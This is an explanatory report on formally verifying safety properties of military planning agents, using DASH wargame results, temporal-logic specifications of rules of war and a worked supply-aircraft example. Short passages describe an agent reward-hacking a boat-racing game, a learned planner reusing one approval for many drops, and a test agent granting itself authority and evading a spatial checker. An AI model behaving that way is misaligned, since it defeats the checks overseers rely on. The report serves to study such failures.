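# Formal verification of safety properties for autonomous military planning agents

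## What is a military planning agent, and what does it mean to verify one?

A military planning agent is software that selects a sequence of actions towards a goal, either for a machine to carry out or for a person to approve. Examples include a program that picks an unmanned aircraft's route and one that drafts a complete candidate plan for a headquarters, with timing, routes and forces. Soldiers call such a plan a course of action, or COA. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification in every case the model allows. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Chip designers and railway-signalling engineers have used formal verification for decades because faults in their products are costly or deadly and testing cannot cover every combination of inputs.

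Planning agents raise the same worry in a harder setting. They work from incomplete reports against an enemy who reacts, and they increasingly contain neural networks, which are trained rather than written line by line. How much anyone can prove about a planner depends first on how it makes its plans.

### Three kinds of planner

In a hand-programmed planner, people write the decision rule. It may be a search for the best route across a map, or a list of instructions such as "if fuel is low, turn back". *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated operational planning, observes that many simulated opponents in military wargames are programmed this way, with fixed scripts, finite-state machines and behaviour trees (branching lists of conditions and actions). Such a program can be wrong, but its author can say what each line means, and a verifier can reason from the lines.

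A learned planner chooses actions using a policy, a rule learned in training that maps each observed state to an action. The policy is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the training program tries the network's actions in a simulator many times and adjusts the network's numerical weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Designers must fix the description of the state, the list of actions and the reward before training. Huang and colleagues think this ties the policy closely to its training environment, so it may do badly when a force brings in new platforms, weapon parameters or deployments. The network is an exact mathematical function, so proofs about it are possible in principle, but they are difficult because its thousands or millions of weights have no individual meaning to reason from.

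A language-model agent takes in written orders and reports and produces a plan as text. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) lists language models among the recent approaches to drafting courses of action quickly. *IFPV* divides the work among four agents. A Pathfinder explores routes, an Analyst assesses the situation, a Planner coordinates the actions of several platforms, and a Validator checks hard constraints before anything runs. Without this check, language models may produce plans that contain conflicting actions, use more resources than are available or require manoeuvres that no vehicle can perform. In simulation, the framework raised mission success by 19.4% over a single language-model call and cut operational cost by 41.7%.

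As that design shows, one system can combine these kinds, for example by putting hand-written checks around a language model. The difference still matters for proof because a language model can plan without an explicit list of possible states, so a prover has no such list to work through.

### The DASH experiments

The US military is already testing AI tools that draft plans for a staff. The Air Force runs a series of short experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in which software teams build planning aids and military crews try them on simulated battles. (The Defense Department's Thunderforge programme brings language-model agents to similar staff work.) Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described the software in the first DASH, held in spring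 2025, as "agentic AI", which starts tasks without waiting for a user's prompt. Officials wanted it to produce first drafts of plans but not to order the use of lethal force. The Air Force has not named the companies or disclosed which of their tools ran on a language model. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the later experiments, has warned of invented output "particularly when utilizing LLMs", which suggests that some did.

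In July 2025, DASH-2 dealt only with choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced 10 in roughly eight seconds, Major General Robert Claude told reporters in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan. Some of their plans would not have worked, and the general described the errors as subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, an omission that an officer skimming the plan could easily miss.

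The official account was more favorable. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, since people under time pressure also pair the wrong weapon with the wrong target. Henley added that one correction to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two vendors each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The tools also ranked their own output, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Because no crew could read that many solutions, a fault in the ranking can do as much harm as a fault in a plan.

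DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom producing full courses of action (COAs). Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (January 2026) that the best tool reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". People took around 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48% of their options viable.

The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. The crews had one hour to solve problems spanning air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. Most participants knew air operations, but they had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and often forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the 97%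 tool, meanwhile, had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the narrative documents for its software. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use, and in the Air Force's scheme, drafting COAs is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The series has since moved on to chains of tools. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how the Air Force linked three tools in May 2026: one proposed actions against a target, another ranked the means, and a third built the COA by adding the support each option needed. One crew completed five or six taskings in the time that a single tasking had taken before. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data were still being analysed. In the July 2026 round, the organisers changed the rules of engagement (the orders that state when, where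 and how a force may act) partway through the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no viability rate for that round, so the DASH-3 figures remain the ones to examine.

### What "viable" leaves unmeasured

Henley's account of DASH-3 gives the two percentages but not the criteria behind them or the number of plans the evaluators judged. Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* requires a COA to be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable from its alternatives and complete, and then to meet any criteria the commander adds, such as a limit on casualties, logistical supportability or political considerations. "Viable and tactically valid" presumably covers feasibility. It is unknown whether the evaluators also checked plans for unacceptable risks or breaches of standing prohibitions.

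The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused the error that General Claude singled out in DASH-2. Staff introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A high score under those conditions is weak evidence that the tools have stopped choosing infrared weapons under cloud.

A viability score also doesn't show how a plan fares against an opponent who adapts. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) places analysis, wargaming, validation and a comparison of risks after courses of action are drafted and before the commander decides. Huang and colleagues argue that even wargaming may be too easy a test, because a scripted opponent cannot respond to the plan. They built an opponent that predicts where the most important platforms will go and moves its defences accordingly. It raised the average suppression rate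 by 31.8% compared with a traditional rule-based validator, so whether a plan passes depends heavily on the opponent used to test it.

Omissions are even harder to see. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out its tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a COA. Experts invented ten crises and wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for a sound analysis. The best model met 62% of them. Across all models, the rate was 58% for requirements whose answer was in a single document and 33% for those that required inference. Six in ten failures were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments and the model wrote "willing regional partners". The study had no human briefs for comparison, so it does not show that models do worse than a human staff. The models met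 72% of the requirements on constraints and restraints, the limits that a plan must respect. The gaps matter for verification because a checker cannot enforce a limit that is not on its list.

Even if the 97% figure were accurate, the options would still need checking. If a tool produced 300 options per problem, as in DASH-2, about nine on each list would be faulty, and nothing would identify which ones.

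### A supply aircraft on a grid

To replace "viable" with something provable, we have to write down what can happen and what must not. In a small example, an unmanned supply aircraft flies over a 5 by 5 grid whose cells are labelled (x, y), with column x and row y each running from 0 to 4. Its base is at (0,0). Cell (2,2) is closed, perhaps because friendly air defences are firing there.

A state is everything the model records about one moment, here the aircraft's position and its fuel f, a whole number from 0 to 10. A transition is a step from one state to the next. Each move takes the aircraft one cell north, south, east or west within the grid and burns one unit of fuel, so a move east changes (x, y, f) to (x + 1, y, f − 1). The aircraft starts each sortie at base with 10 units and cannot refuel on the way. At base it may also stay parked without burning fuel. With 24 open cells and 11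 fuel levels, the model has 24 × 11 = 264 states.

The planner can still order a move into (2,2), and the model treats that move as a violation that takes the aircraft out of the 264 states. A modeler could easily make the order impossible instead, but then every planner would pass the check, even an unsafe one.

The aircraft must never enter the closed cell, (2,2), and must always hold enough fuel to return. The closed cell never lengthens the shortest route home from an open cell (x, y), which takes x + y moves. The fuel rule is therefore f ≥ x + y, and 168 of the 264 states satisfy it. At (3,1) the aircraft needs 4 units of fuel. With 3 it is still flying, but no policy can bring it home, so the rule must require enough fuel for the return trip rather than just forbid an empty tank.

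All three kinds of planner could fly this aircraft. A programmer might write the rule "move only to an open cell from which the remaining fuel covers the trip home". The proof that this rule keeps the aircraft safe is short because it only has to show that no permitted step breaks either requirement. A learned planner would feed x, y and f into a network that outputs a direction. A language model would receive a request for supplies and reply with a route.

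Checking a route takes much less work than verifying the planner that produced it. Replaying the route east, east, north, north through the transitions shows that the fourth move enters (2,2). Verifying the planner means showing that it never issues a route that enters (2,2), whatever state or request it starts from. The DASH crews checked individual plans, partly from memory.

### Safety, liveness and time

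Both of the aircraft's rules are safety properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens, so a finite run, meaning a finite sequence of states, is enough to show a violation. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as a delivery at (3,1). No finite run can refute it, because an aircraft that has sat at base for a thousand steps may still take off on the next one. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, since any run that reaches step 20 without a delivery violates "deliver within 20 steps". Military orders usually have deadlines, so many of them can be refuted by a finite run.

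A planner that never leaves base satisfies both safety rules, so safety alone is a poor description of what a commander wants. The two kinds of property can also conflict. A delivery to (4,4) takes eight moves and leaves 2 units of fuel, but the return needs 8. No policy can both make that delivery and keep the fuel rule, and the same is true for any drop point more than five moves from base. One practical use of a formal model is to find such conflicts before the mission.

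Specifications of this sort use temporal operators, which attach a time to an ordinary statement:

- "Always p" means that p holds now and in every later state of the run. Textbooks write it G p. The fuel rule is G (f ≥ x + y).
- "Eventually p", or F p, means that p holds now or in some later state, as in F (aircraft at (3,1)).
- "At some time in the past p", or O p (for "once"), means that p holds now or held in some earlier state.

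The past operator suits rules about permission. "The aircraft drops its load only if the staff has approved the drop" becomes G (drop → O approved), where the arrow means "implies". The formula refers to the past but is still a safety property, since a single drop without prior approval violates it. Checking it requires an extra yes-or-no entry in the state to record whether approval has been given, which doubles the number of states from 264 to 528. Each further rule that needs such a record can double the number again, and realistic models grow large very quickly.

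### Three strengths of evidence

A proof about a model covers every case in the model, without relying on probability. For the supply aircraft, it would cover all routes from base, including those no tester would think of. But the proof applies to the real aircraft only as far as the model is accurate. If a headwind doubles the fuel each move uses, an aircraft at (3,1) with 4 units satisfies the proven rule but runs out of fuel halfway home. The specification can also be incomplete. If the staff forgot to list a second closed cell, a proof that the aircraft avoids (2,2) doesn't show that it avoids the other one.

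A statistical bound is an upper limit on how often a planner fails across a distribution of missions, which describes what conditions arise and how often. If testers draw 1,000 missions independently from the distribution and see no failure, they can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. They don't need to know how the planner works, which makes the method attractive for neural networks. The bound holds only for missions drawn from that distribution. An enemy who studies the planner will look for the rare conditions in which it fails and create them on purpose, and the bound does not cover missions altered in this way.

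Testing that finds no failure is weaker evidence than either. Twenty routes picked by an experienced officer may be very good tests, but they were not drawn at random, so they cannot be used to estimate the failure rate on other routes. A single failed run refutes the claim that a property always holds, but twenty successful runs do not prove it.

The 97% from DASH-3 is not a statistical bound on the tool's true pass rate. A bound would depend on how many plans were tested. At 95% confidence, 32 passes out of 33 would put the true rate at no less than about 84%, while 970 out of 1,000 would put it at no less than about 96%. These bounds also assume that the plans were independent and the problems randomly drawn, but the organisers designed their scenario to stretch the crews.

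Developers may not mean the same thing by "verification" as this report does. Huang and colleagues, for example, use the word for their simulated battles against an adaptive opponent, which this report would call demanding tests. If the opponent defeats a plan, the planners learn that it can fail in that simulator, but a plan that survives might still lose to a cleverer opponent.

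## Which military rules can be written as formal specifications?

Armed forces write their rules for officers, who can fill in what the wording leaves open, but a verifier needs a formula that is true or false on every run of the model. Some military rules translate into such formulas almost word for word, while others contain a term that nobody has managed to define for a computer. How easily a rule can be formalized depends mostly on what information a computer would need to detect a breach.

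### Four classes of rule

| Class | Examples | Formula | What the proof takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules | Stay out of closed airspace; keep a fuel reserve; keep two aircraft apart | G ¬(x = 2 ∧ y = 2); G (f ≥ x + y); G (d ≥ 2) | Sensors and the map |
| Data rules | Drop only after approval; drop within six steps of approval; never drop on a protected site | G (drop → O approved); G (drop → O≤6 approved); G (drop → (x, y) ∉ L) | Records that people or other systems supply |
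| Probability rules | Lose no more than 5% of sorties | P≥0.95 (G ¬lost) | Estimates of the threat |
| Judgement rules | Attack only military objectives; cause no excessive civilian harm; fire only on hostile intent | None | Not applicable |

In these formulas, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", d is the distance in cells between two aircraft, and L is a list of protected cells. O≤6 limits "at some time in the past" to the last six steps. P≥0.95 requires what follows it to hold with at least 95% probability.

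State rules are the easiest to prove because they use only the vehicle's own measurements and a map. But they still depend on a sensor. If an enemy interferes with satellite navigation, the supply aircraft may compute its position as (1,2) while it flies over (2,2). The formula then holds for the computed position even though the aircraft is breaking the rule.

For a data rule, a verifier can prove that no drop happens without an earlier approval in the log. The proof doesn't show who entered the approval or whether the list L is up to date. Some lists also require judgement. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, gives nuclear power stations special protection from attack, and their coordinates are easy to list. But a station loses that protection if it supplies electricity "in regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an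 attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A cautious staff can keep the rule computable by leaving out the exception and treating every station as protected, though this gives up an option the law might allow.

No single run can violate a probability rule. Suppose each move carries a 0.5% chance of losing the supply aircraft. A delivery to (3,1) and back takes eight moves, so the aircraft survives with probability 0.995⁸, about 96%, and the route meets the 95% limit. If the chance is 1% per move, survival falls to about 92% and the same route fails. Intelligence staff can rarely tell those two threat levels apart. Planners often estimate survival from simulated missions, but the simulations also need threat estimates.

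### Terms the law leaves to judgement

The Protocol's rules on attack show where the judgement rules get stuck. (The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.)

Distinction is the duty to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object qualifies only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A specification can state a bridge's coordinates and load limit, but whether the bridge's contribution is "effective" depends on what the enemy intends to send across it, which may change within a day. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take "a direct part in hostilities", and lawyers have long argued over what counts as "direct", for example when a civilian drives an ammunition truck.

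In doubtful cases, the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the law does not require one particular level of certainty. In their view, a fixed threshold neither matches how forces choose targets nor captures the balance that the law strikes. If they are right, a specification such as "attack only if the probability that the target is civilian is below 5%" would misstate the law, whatever fixed percentage it used.

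Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This could be written as G (attack → H ≤ k × A), where H is the expected harm, A is the anticipated advantage and k sets the threshold for "excessive". H must combine deaths, injuries and damaged buildings into one number, and lawyers have not settled how much indirect harm to include, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its power supply. A has no unit, and the treaty gives no value for k. A related rule in Article 57 is closer to being computable. When several targets offer a "similar military advantage", the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. This requires only ranking the targets by harm, although someone must still decide which advantages are similar.

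The term "hostile intent" comes from rules of engagement. The Protocol uses "hostile act", which a sensor can at least record. A radar track may show that a boat turned towards a ship and sped up, but an attacker or a fisherman avoiding rocks could produce the same track. A staff can replace intent with a list of signs, such as speed, heading, distance and unanswered warnings. A verifier can check that list, but it is a different rule, and a lawyer ought to approve the substitution.

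Another approach leaves the judgement with people and checks only that they have made it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing rules of engagement and mission plans as clauses that a machine enforces after a legal officer has reviewed them. For selected kinds of engagement, the system may use force only after each designated officer has separately allowed it. For two officers, A and B, this is roughly G (engage → O allowed by A ∧ O allowed by B). This turns a judgement rule into a data rule, so one can prove that no engagement goes ahead without both permissions. The proof does not cover whether the officers judged correctly or had time to judge.

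### A medical-evacuation order, step by step

Real orders often mix several classes. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) translates into formal specifications a standing order for a language-model agent that helps medical staff arrange evacuation flights. The order bars aircraft flying under the protective medical marking from carrying anything outside their medical function. It allows the staff to share casualty records only with facilities under a medical-sharing arrangement, and only with authority for that casualty. It also requires urgent casualties to leave within the hour.

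In Kekatos and colleagues' example of a breach, the agent obtains the marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft over. Each step looks lawful by itself, but the manifest's free text now mentions ammunition, while the cargo field still reads "cargo". To catch this, a checker must take into account where the aircraft is, what happened earlier and what the text means. Kekatos and colleagues therefore split the order into spatial, temporal and textual parts.

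The spatial part works on a graph, a set of points joined by links. Some points are places, such as landing zones and enemy weapons, with links measured in kilometres. Other points are computers, joined by one-way data channels. Each computer belongs to a release domain such as "medical" or "partner". A channel inside a domain has length 0 and one that crosses a boundary has length 1. The same kind of question, whether one point can reach another, then covers both aircraft and records:

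- No computer that holds a casualty record may be in a forbidden domain, or be able to reach one through open channels.
- No enemy weapon may reach the landing zone within a set distance along a path free of masking terrain, such as a ridge.
- At least one copy of every casualty record must stay in a medical store.

The masking condition matters because choosing by distance alone would give the wrong landing zone. In their example, where the minimum distance is 4 km, a zone 3 km from a threat fails, but one at 2.5 km passes because terrain shields it.

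The temporal part uses the past operator O. For a record r and a recipient X, it requires G (share(r, X) → O≤w authority(r, X)), which means that r may be shared with X only if authority to do so was given within the time window w. The authority is specific to both the record and the recipient, so permission to share one casualty's file does not cover another's. A launch requires recent medical clearance and recent launch authority. Deleting the last copy of a record requires a prior release from the duty to keep it.

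The textual part supplies facts that the other two need, such as whether a file identifies a casualty or a load includes ammunition. If a file carries an official marking, the checker gives a definite answer. If the checker has only free text, it reports "presumably", and the staff can choose whether a presumed violation blocks the action or goes to a person. Kekatos and colleagues' version looks for words on a fixed list, so anyone who words the manifest differently can get past it.

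The three parts meet in the rule on medical marking, which one can write as

G ((beyond the line ∧ marked) → ¬ non-medical load).

The checker determines whether the aircraft is "beyond the line" from its position, whether it is "marked" from the event history, and what it is carrying from the text of the manifest. The position only determines whether the rule applies. If the checker treated being beyond the line as a violation in itself, it would reject every lawful medical flight across the front.

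The formula does not capture all of the law. Displaying a medical emblem on an ammunition flight may amount to perfidy, but Article 37 makes perfidy depend on an "intent to betray" the enemy's confidence, which no monitor can establish. The formula covers only the observable facts, so it is closer to Article 38, the ban on improper use of the emblem. It also omits an exception in Article 28, which lets medical aircraft carry small arms taken from the wounded on board and light weapons for the crew's self-defence. A word list that flags "rifle" would therefore stop some lawful flights.

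The translation changes the one-hour limit more seriously. The formula permits a launch for an urgent casualty only if the report arrived within the past hour. An agent that never launches satisfies it, although the order was meant to hurry the aircraft. Worse, a system that enforced the formula literally would forbid a launch for someone who had already waited 61 minutes. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot express liveness properties, such as the obligation that "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

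### Why one formula cannot cover every network

The rule that a record must not be able to reach a forbidden computer is called containment, and it runs into a limit of the logic itself. The temporal part uses metric first-order temporal logic, which can express "some", "every" and time windows. In that logic, a leak from computer a to computer b over one or two channels is easy to state:

link(a, b) ∨ ∃c (link(a, c) ∧ link(c, b)).

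Here ∨ means "or" and ∃c means "there is some computer c". A leak over three channels needs another alternative in the formula, as does each longer leak. The formula can list only finitely many alternatives, so a large enough network can have a leak too long for it to cover. Kekatos and colleagues show that no single formula in this logic expresses containment correctly for networks of every size.

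A first-order formula of fixed size can't detect every leak through a chain of computers, because its truth depends only on each computer's surroundings out to a fixed number of steps. For example, one long chain might run from the casualty record to a forbidden partner, and another from an empty computer to a harmless archive. Swapping the far halves of the two chains connects the record to the archive instead and removes the leak. If the chains are long enough, though, the surroundings of every computer look the same as before within that number of steps. The formula therefore has the same truth value on both networks, which is wrong for one of them. Time operators don't help, since they range over past and future moments and the leak may exist at the first one.

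The result does not apply to a known network with a bounded number of computers. If the network has at most n computers, any leak can follow a route that visits no computer twice and so has at most n − 1 channels. A formula with n − 1 alternatives, one for each possible route length, covers all such routes. Because it refers to whichever channels are currently open, it stays correct as channels open and close, provided the network never exceeds n computers. A formula that instead lists the routes in today's network goes out of date as soon as someone opens a new channel. In one of the attacks that Kekatos and colleagues consider, a record escapes when a new channel is opened.

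The supply aircraft's fuel rule has the same weakness. The expression x + y is the length of the shortest route home, calculated in advance for one map. If the staff closes more cells during the flight, the shortest route may become longer. The rule must then require an open route home of at most f moves. Because f never exceeds 10, a finite formula can still express this.

The result has modest practical importance. It limits only one family of logics. Richer logics with recursion can express containment, and an ordinary route-finding algorithm can check it. Kekatos and colleagues also concede that mission networks are small. Still, the result gives engineers a reason to pair the temporal checker with a separate spatial one.

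### From the ethical governor to ASIMOV

Efforts to build the law of war into software began well before language models. From about 2007, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech developed an "ethical governor" that sits between a robot's planner and its weapon. It checks each proposed use of force against a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The robot may fire only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. The governor also estimates the damage to civilians and varies the weapon and aim point to reduce it.

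The governor's logic is simple enough to verify. Its inputs are harder to verify, because another component must first classify the people in view as combatants and assign a value to the target. A proof about the governor would show only that it applies its rules correctly to those inputs.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is instead trying to measure how autonomous weapons behave. Its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) seeks numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. When DARPA (2024) announced the seven contractors, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a two-phase, 24-month programme.

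One of the latest results, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team led by the software company Kitware. *REBAR* credits DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but Kitware (2024) announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract for a benchmark of this kind. The maker of the simulator used in *REBAR* also joined the programme, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Duality AI Partners with Two Teams* (2025).

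REBAR starts from the Defense Department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). Diller and colleagues break these down into 135 "observables" that a simulator can log, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. The drone passes or fails each observable at a difficulty set by conditions such as fog, rain and altitude. The score for a group of observables is the lowest difficulty among those that the drone passed, and the confidence is the share that it passed. Quoting the score without the confidence will mislead people, because failing an easy test can raise the score. In their worked example, the drone fails its easiest test on the second run, which raises its score from 30 to 50 and lowers its confidence from 100% to about 67%.

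Diller and colleagues then tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. It classified vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians nearby, even in the easy configurations, and they conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. Their conditions for engaging a target cover detection confidence, multiple viewpoints and consistent labels, but not bystanders. The benchmark could detect this gap without a definition of "excessive" because it checked how near the bystanders were.

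A group at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, has tried treating proportionality as a number. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that acceptable ethical measures already exist and ask how to weigh them. (The paper credits the US Defense Department but does not name ASIMOV.) They compare two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. If w is the weight on force protection, the totals are 15w + 4(1 − w) and 8w + 10(1 − w), and the first scenario ranks higher when w is above 6/13, or about 0.46. Their three methods give weights of 0.54, 0.50 and 0.07, so two rank the first scenario higher and one ranks the second higher.

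The methods derive these weights from how the measures vary across simulations, not from the law. As Akay and colleagues point out, casualties would therefore count for less if they were high in every scenario. That is hard to reconcile with a rule against excessive harm. Even the 0.07, from the method that includes an expert's opinion, arises because the simulated results for proportionality differed more from the expert's expectations, not because the expert cared 13 times as much about proportionality. Akay and colleagues leave measuring proportionality itself to future work.

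### What a proof inherits from its specification

A proof covers only what someone has specified. *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, a set of slides by Redfield from the US Naval Research Laboratory, gives the example of a robot picking up a cup. Engineers can ask whether the robot is able to pick up a cup and which cup it picks up, but someone also has to ask whether it should be picking up a cup at all. Formal verification can help with the first two questions only after people have answered the last. Redfield also lists as unsolved the problem of working out, after a failure, whether the task description left something out or the model of the environment was wrong.

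Omissions from a specification are more dangerous with a learned planner, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the designers never thought to forbid. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets as they reappeared, without ever finishing the race.

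The supply aircraft's approval rule, G (drop → O approved), has a similar weakness. Suppose training rewards each delivery and asking for approval takes a step. The planner can learn to get approval once and then make every later drop without asking again. All its runs satisfy the formula, so the proof succeeds. A human programmer would probably have understood that an approval covers one drop. Numbering the drops and requiring G (drop(k) → O≤6 approved(k)) fixes this by tying each approval to one drop, just as the medical order ties each authority to one casualty and one recipient.

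Even that version doesn't specify who may give the approval. When Kekatos and colleagues tested their own system, they found that the agent could grant itself the authority a rule required, and that several tools could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the spatial check. The specification, rather than the written rules, was at fault because it didn't cover who could grant authority or which tools could produce the forbidden effect.

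Defenders of formal methods reply that an incomplete specification still rules out definite harms. A proof that the aircraft never enters (2,2) remains valid if a second closed cell is discovered, and the staff can then add that cell and prove that the aircraft avoids both. This argument is sound but limited. It justifies starting with the prohibitions that everyone agrees on while lawyers argue about the rest. It also favours rules strict enough that compliance doesn't depend on a term nobody can define. For example, a planner with no authority to release a weapon cannot make a disproportionate attack with one, whatever "excessive" means.

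But excluding one harm does not always reduce harm overall. If (2,2) is closed and a village lies under (2,1), the rule may lead to more flights over the village, because a planner that minimises distance will take that route. A safe-side rule also depends on accurate inputs. A ban on marking any target within 500 metres of a detected person would have prevented many of the REBAR drone's errors but also blocked some legitimate reports. If the camera misses the person, the drone can mark the target and still satisfy the ban.

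## How are hand-programmed planners proved safe?

A verifier can check a hand-programmed planner's decision rule as well as the routes it produces. Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a model and either proves the property or finds a counterexample, a run that breaks it. Deductive proof, also called theorem proving, argues from the rule without listing states. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers and found that 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving.

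### Checking every state of the supply aircraft

Suppose first that the supply aircraft's planner may order any move within the grid. A model checker starts from the initial state, (0, 0, 10), and lists every state reachable in one move, then in two, and so on. It tests each new state against the specification and skips states it has already visited. On the fourth move it reaches (2,2) and reports the route, for example east, east, north, north. No shorter route breaks the rule, because the search checks all shorter routes first. If the staff reopened (2,2), the search would continue to the sixth move, when an aircraft that has flown straight out is six moves from base with only 4 units of fuel.

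Now suppose the programmer restricts the planner as follows:

- It may order moves only into open cells.
- It may order an outward move, which raises x + y by one, only if f ≥ x + y + 2.
- It may order an inward move, which lowers x + y by one, at any fuel level.

The aircraft has to keep moving in the air and can wait only at base. The extra 2 units cover the outward move and the move that reverses it.

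The search now finds 1 state before take-off, 2 new ones after the first move, and 4, 6, 8 and 10 after the next four moves. The fuel limit then forces the aircraft back towards base, and the number of new states falls to 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1. The aircraft can therefore reach only 52 of the model's 264 states. All 52 satisfy the fuel rule, none is in the closed cell, and no permitted move leads out of the set. This proves that every route the planner could order obeys both rules.

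### A proof without a list of states

The same result follows from an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The difficulty is choosing the condition. An obvious one, "the aircraft is not out of fuel away from base", is true in all 52 reachable states but is not inductive. It holds at (3,1) with 1 unit of fuel, but a permitted inward move from there takes the aircraft to (2,1) with an empty tank. The aircraft can never be at (3,1) with 1 unit, but the condition does not exclude that state, so the induction fails.

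The stronger condition f ≥ x + y does work. It holds at the start, since 10 ≥ 0. If it holds in some state, it also holds after each permitted step:

- **Outward move:** The planner may order it only if f ≥ x + y + 2. Afterwards the fuel is f − 1, which is at least x + y + 1, the new distance to base.
- **Inward move:** Before the move, f ≥ x + y. Afterwards the fuel is f − 1, which is at least x + y − 1, again the new distance.

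Waiting at base changes neither side of the condition, so it holds throughout every run. Away from base, x + y is at least 1, so the tank is never empty there, and the stronger condition implies the weaker one.

The proof must also show that an airborne aircraft always has a permitted move. When f equals x + y, the planner may not order an outward move, so there must be an open cell nearer home. Away from base, x or y is positive, so the cell to the west or south is nearer home. The closed cell blocks only two of these homeward moves. The aircraft cannot go west from (3,2), but it can go south to (3,1), and it cannot go south from (2,3), but it can go west to (1,3). Since every move burns fuel, a sortie lasts at most ten moves, and it can end only at base.

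This step depends on the map. If the staff had closed (2,0) instead, an aircraft at (3,1) with 4 units could obey all the planner's restrictions and still fly south to (3,0), where its only inward cell would be the closed one.

The proof does not depend on the size of the grid or the tank. It also works for a 500 by 500 grid and a 1,000-unit tank, a model with about 250 million states, provided the closed cell is not on either of the edges that meet at base. But someone had to think of the right invariant, whereas a model checker needs only the model and the property.

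### State explosion

A second supply aircraft would raise the number of combined states from 264 to 264², or 69,696. Three aircraft would have about 18 million, and four would have nearly 5 billion. This growth, called state explosion, is the main limit on model checking. If the checker runs out of time or memory before it finds a counterexample, the property remains unproved.

In *GRAVITAS*, Bride, Dong and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on a planner for the REMUS-100, a small underwater survey vehicle. Three of them worked for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Their system makes plans with a model checker, which tests whether the model can reach a state in which the vehicle has surveyed the required areas and arrived at its recovery point. The run that reaches that state becomes the plan. For the supply aircraft, the model checker would test whether the model can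 reach "delivered to (3,1) and back at base".

On the kind of chip fitted to the vehicle, choosing the order of five survey areas took 0.16 seconds. Choosing where to enter and leave each area as well took 0.14 seconds for two areas, 3.2 for three, 40 for four and 291 for five. Bride and colleagues considered this more detailed planning feasible only for fewer than three areas, even though the vehicle travels at 5.4 km/h, which leaves plenty of time for planning. For larger problems, they suggest generating a plan with a faster, unproven planner and then replaying only that plan in the verified model.

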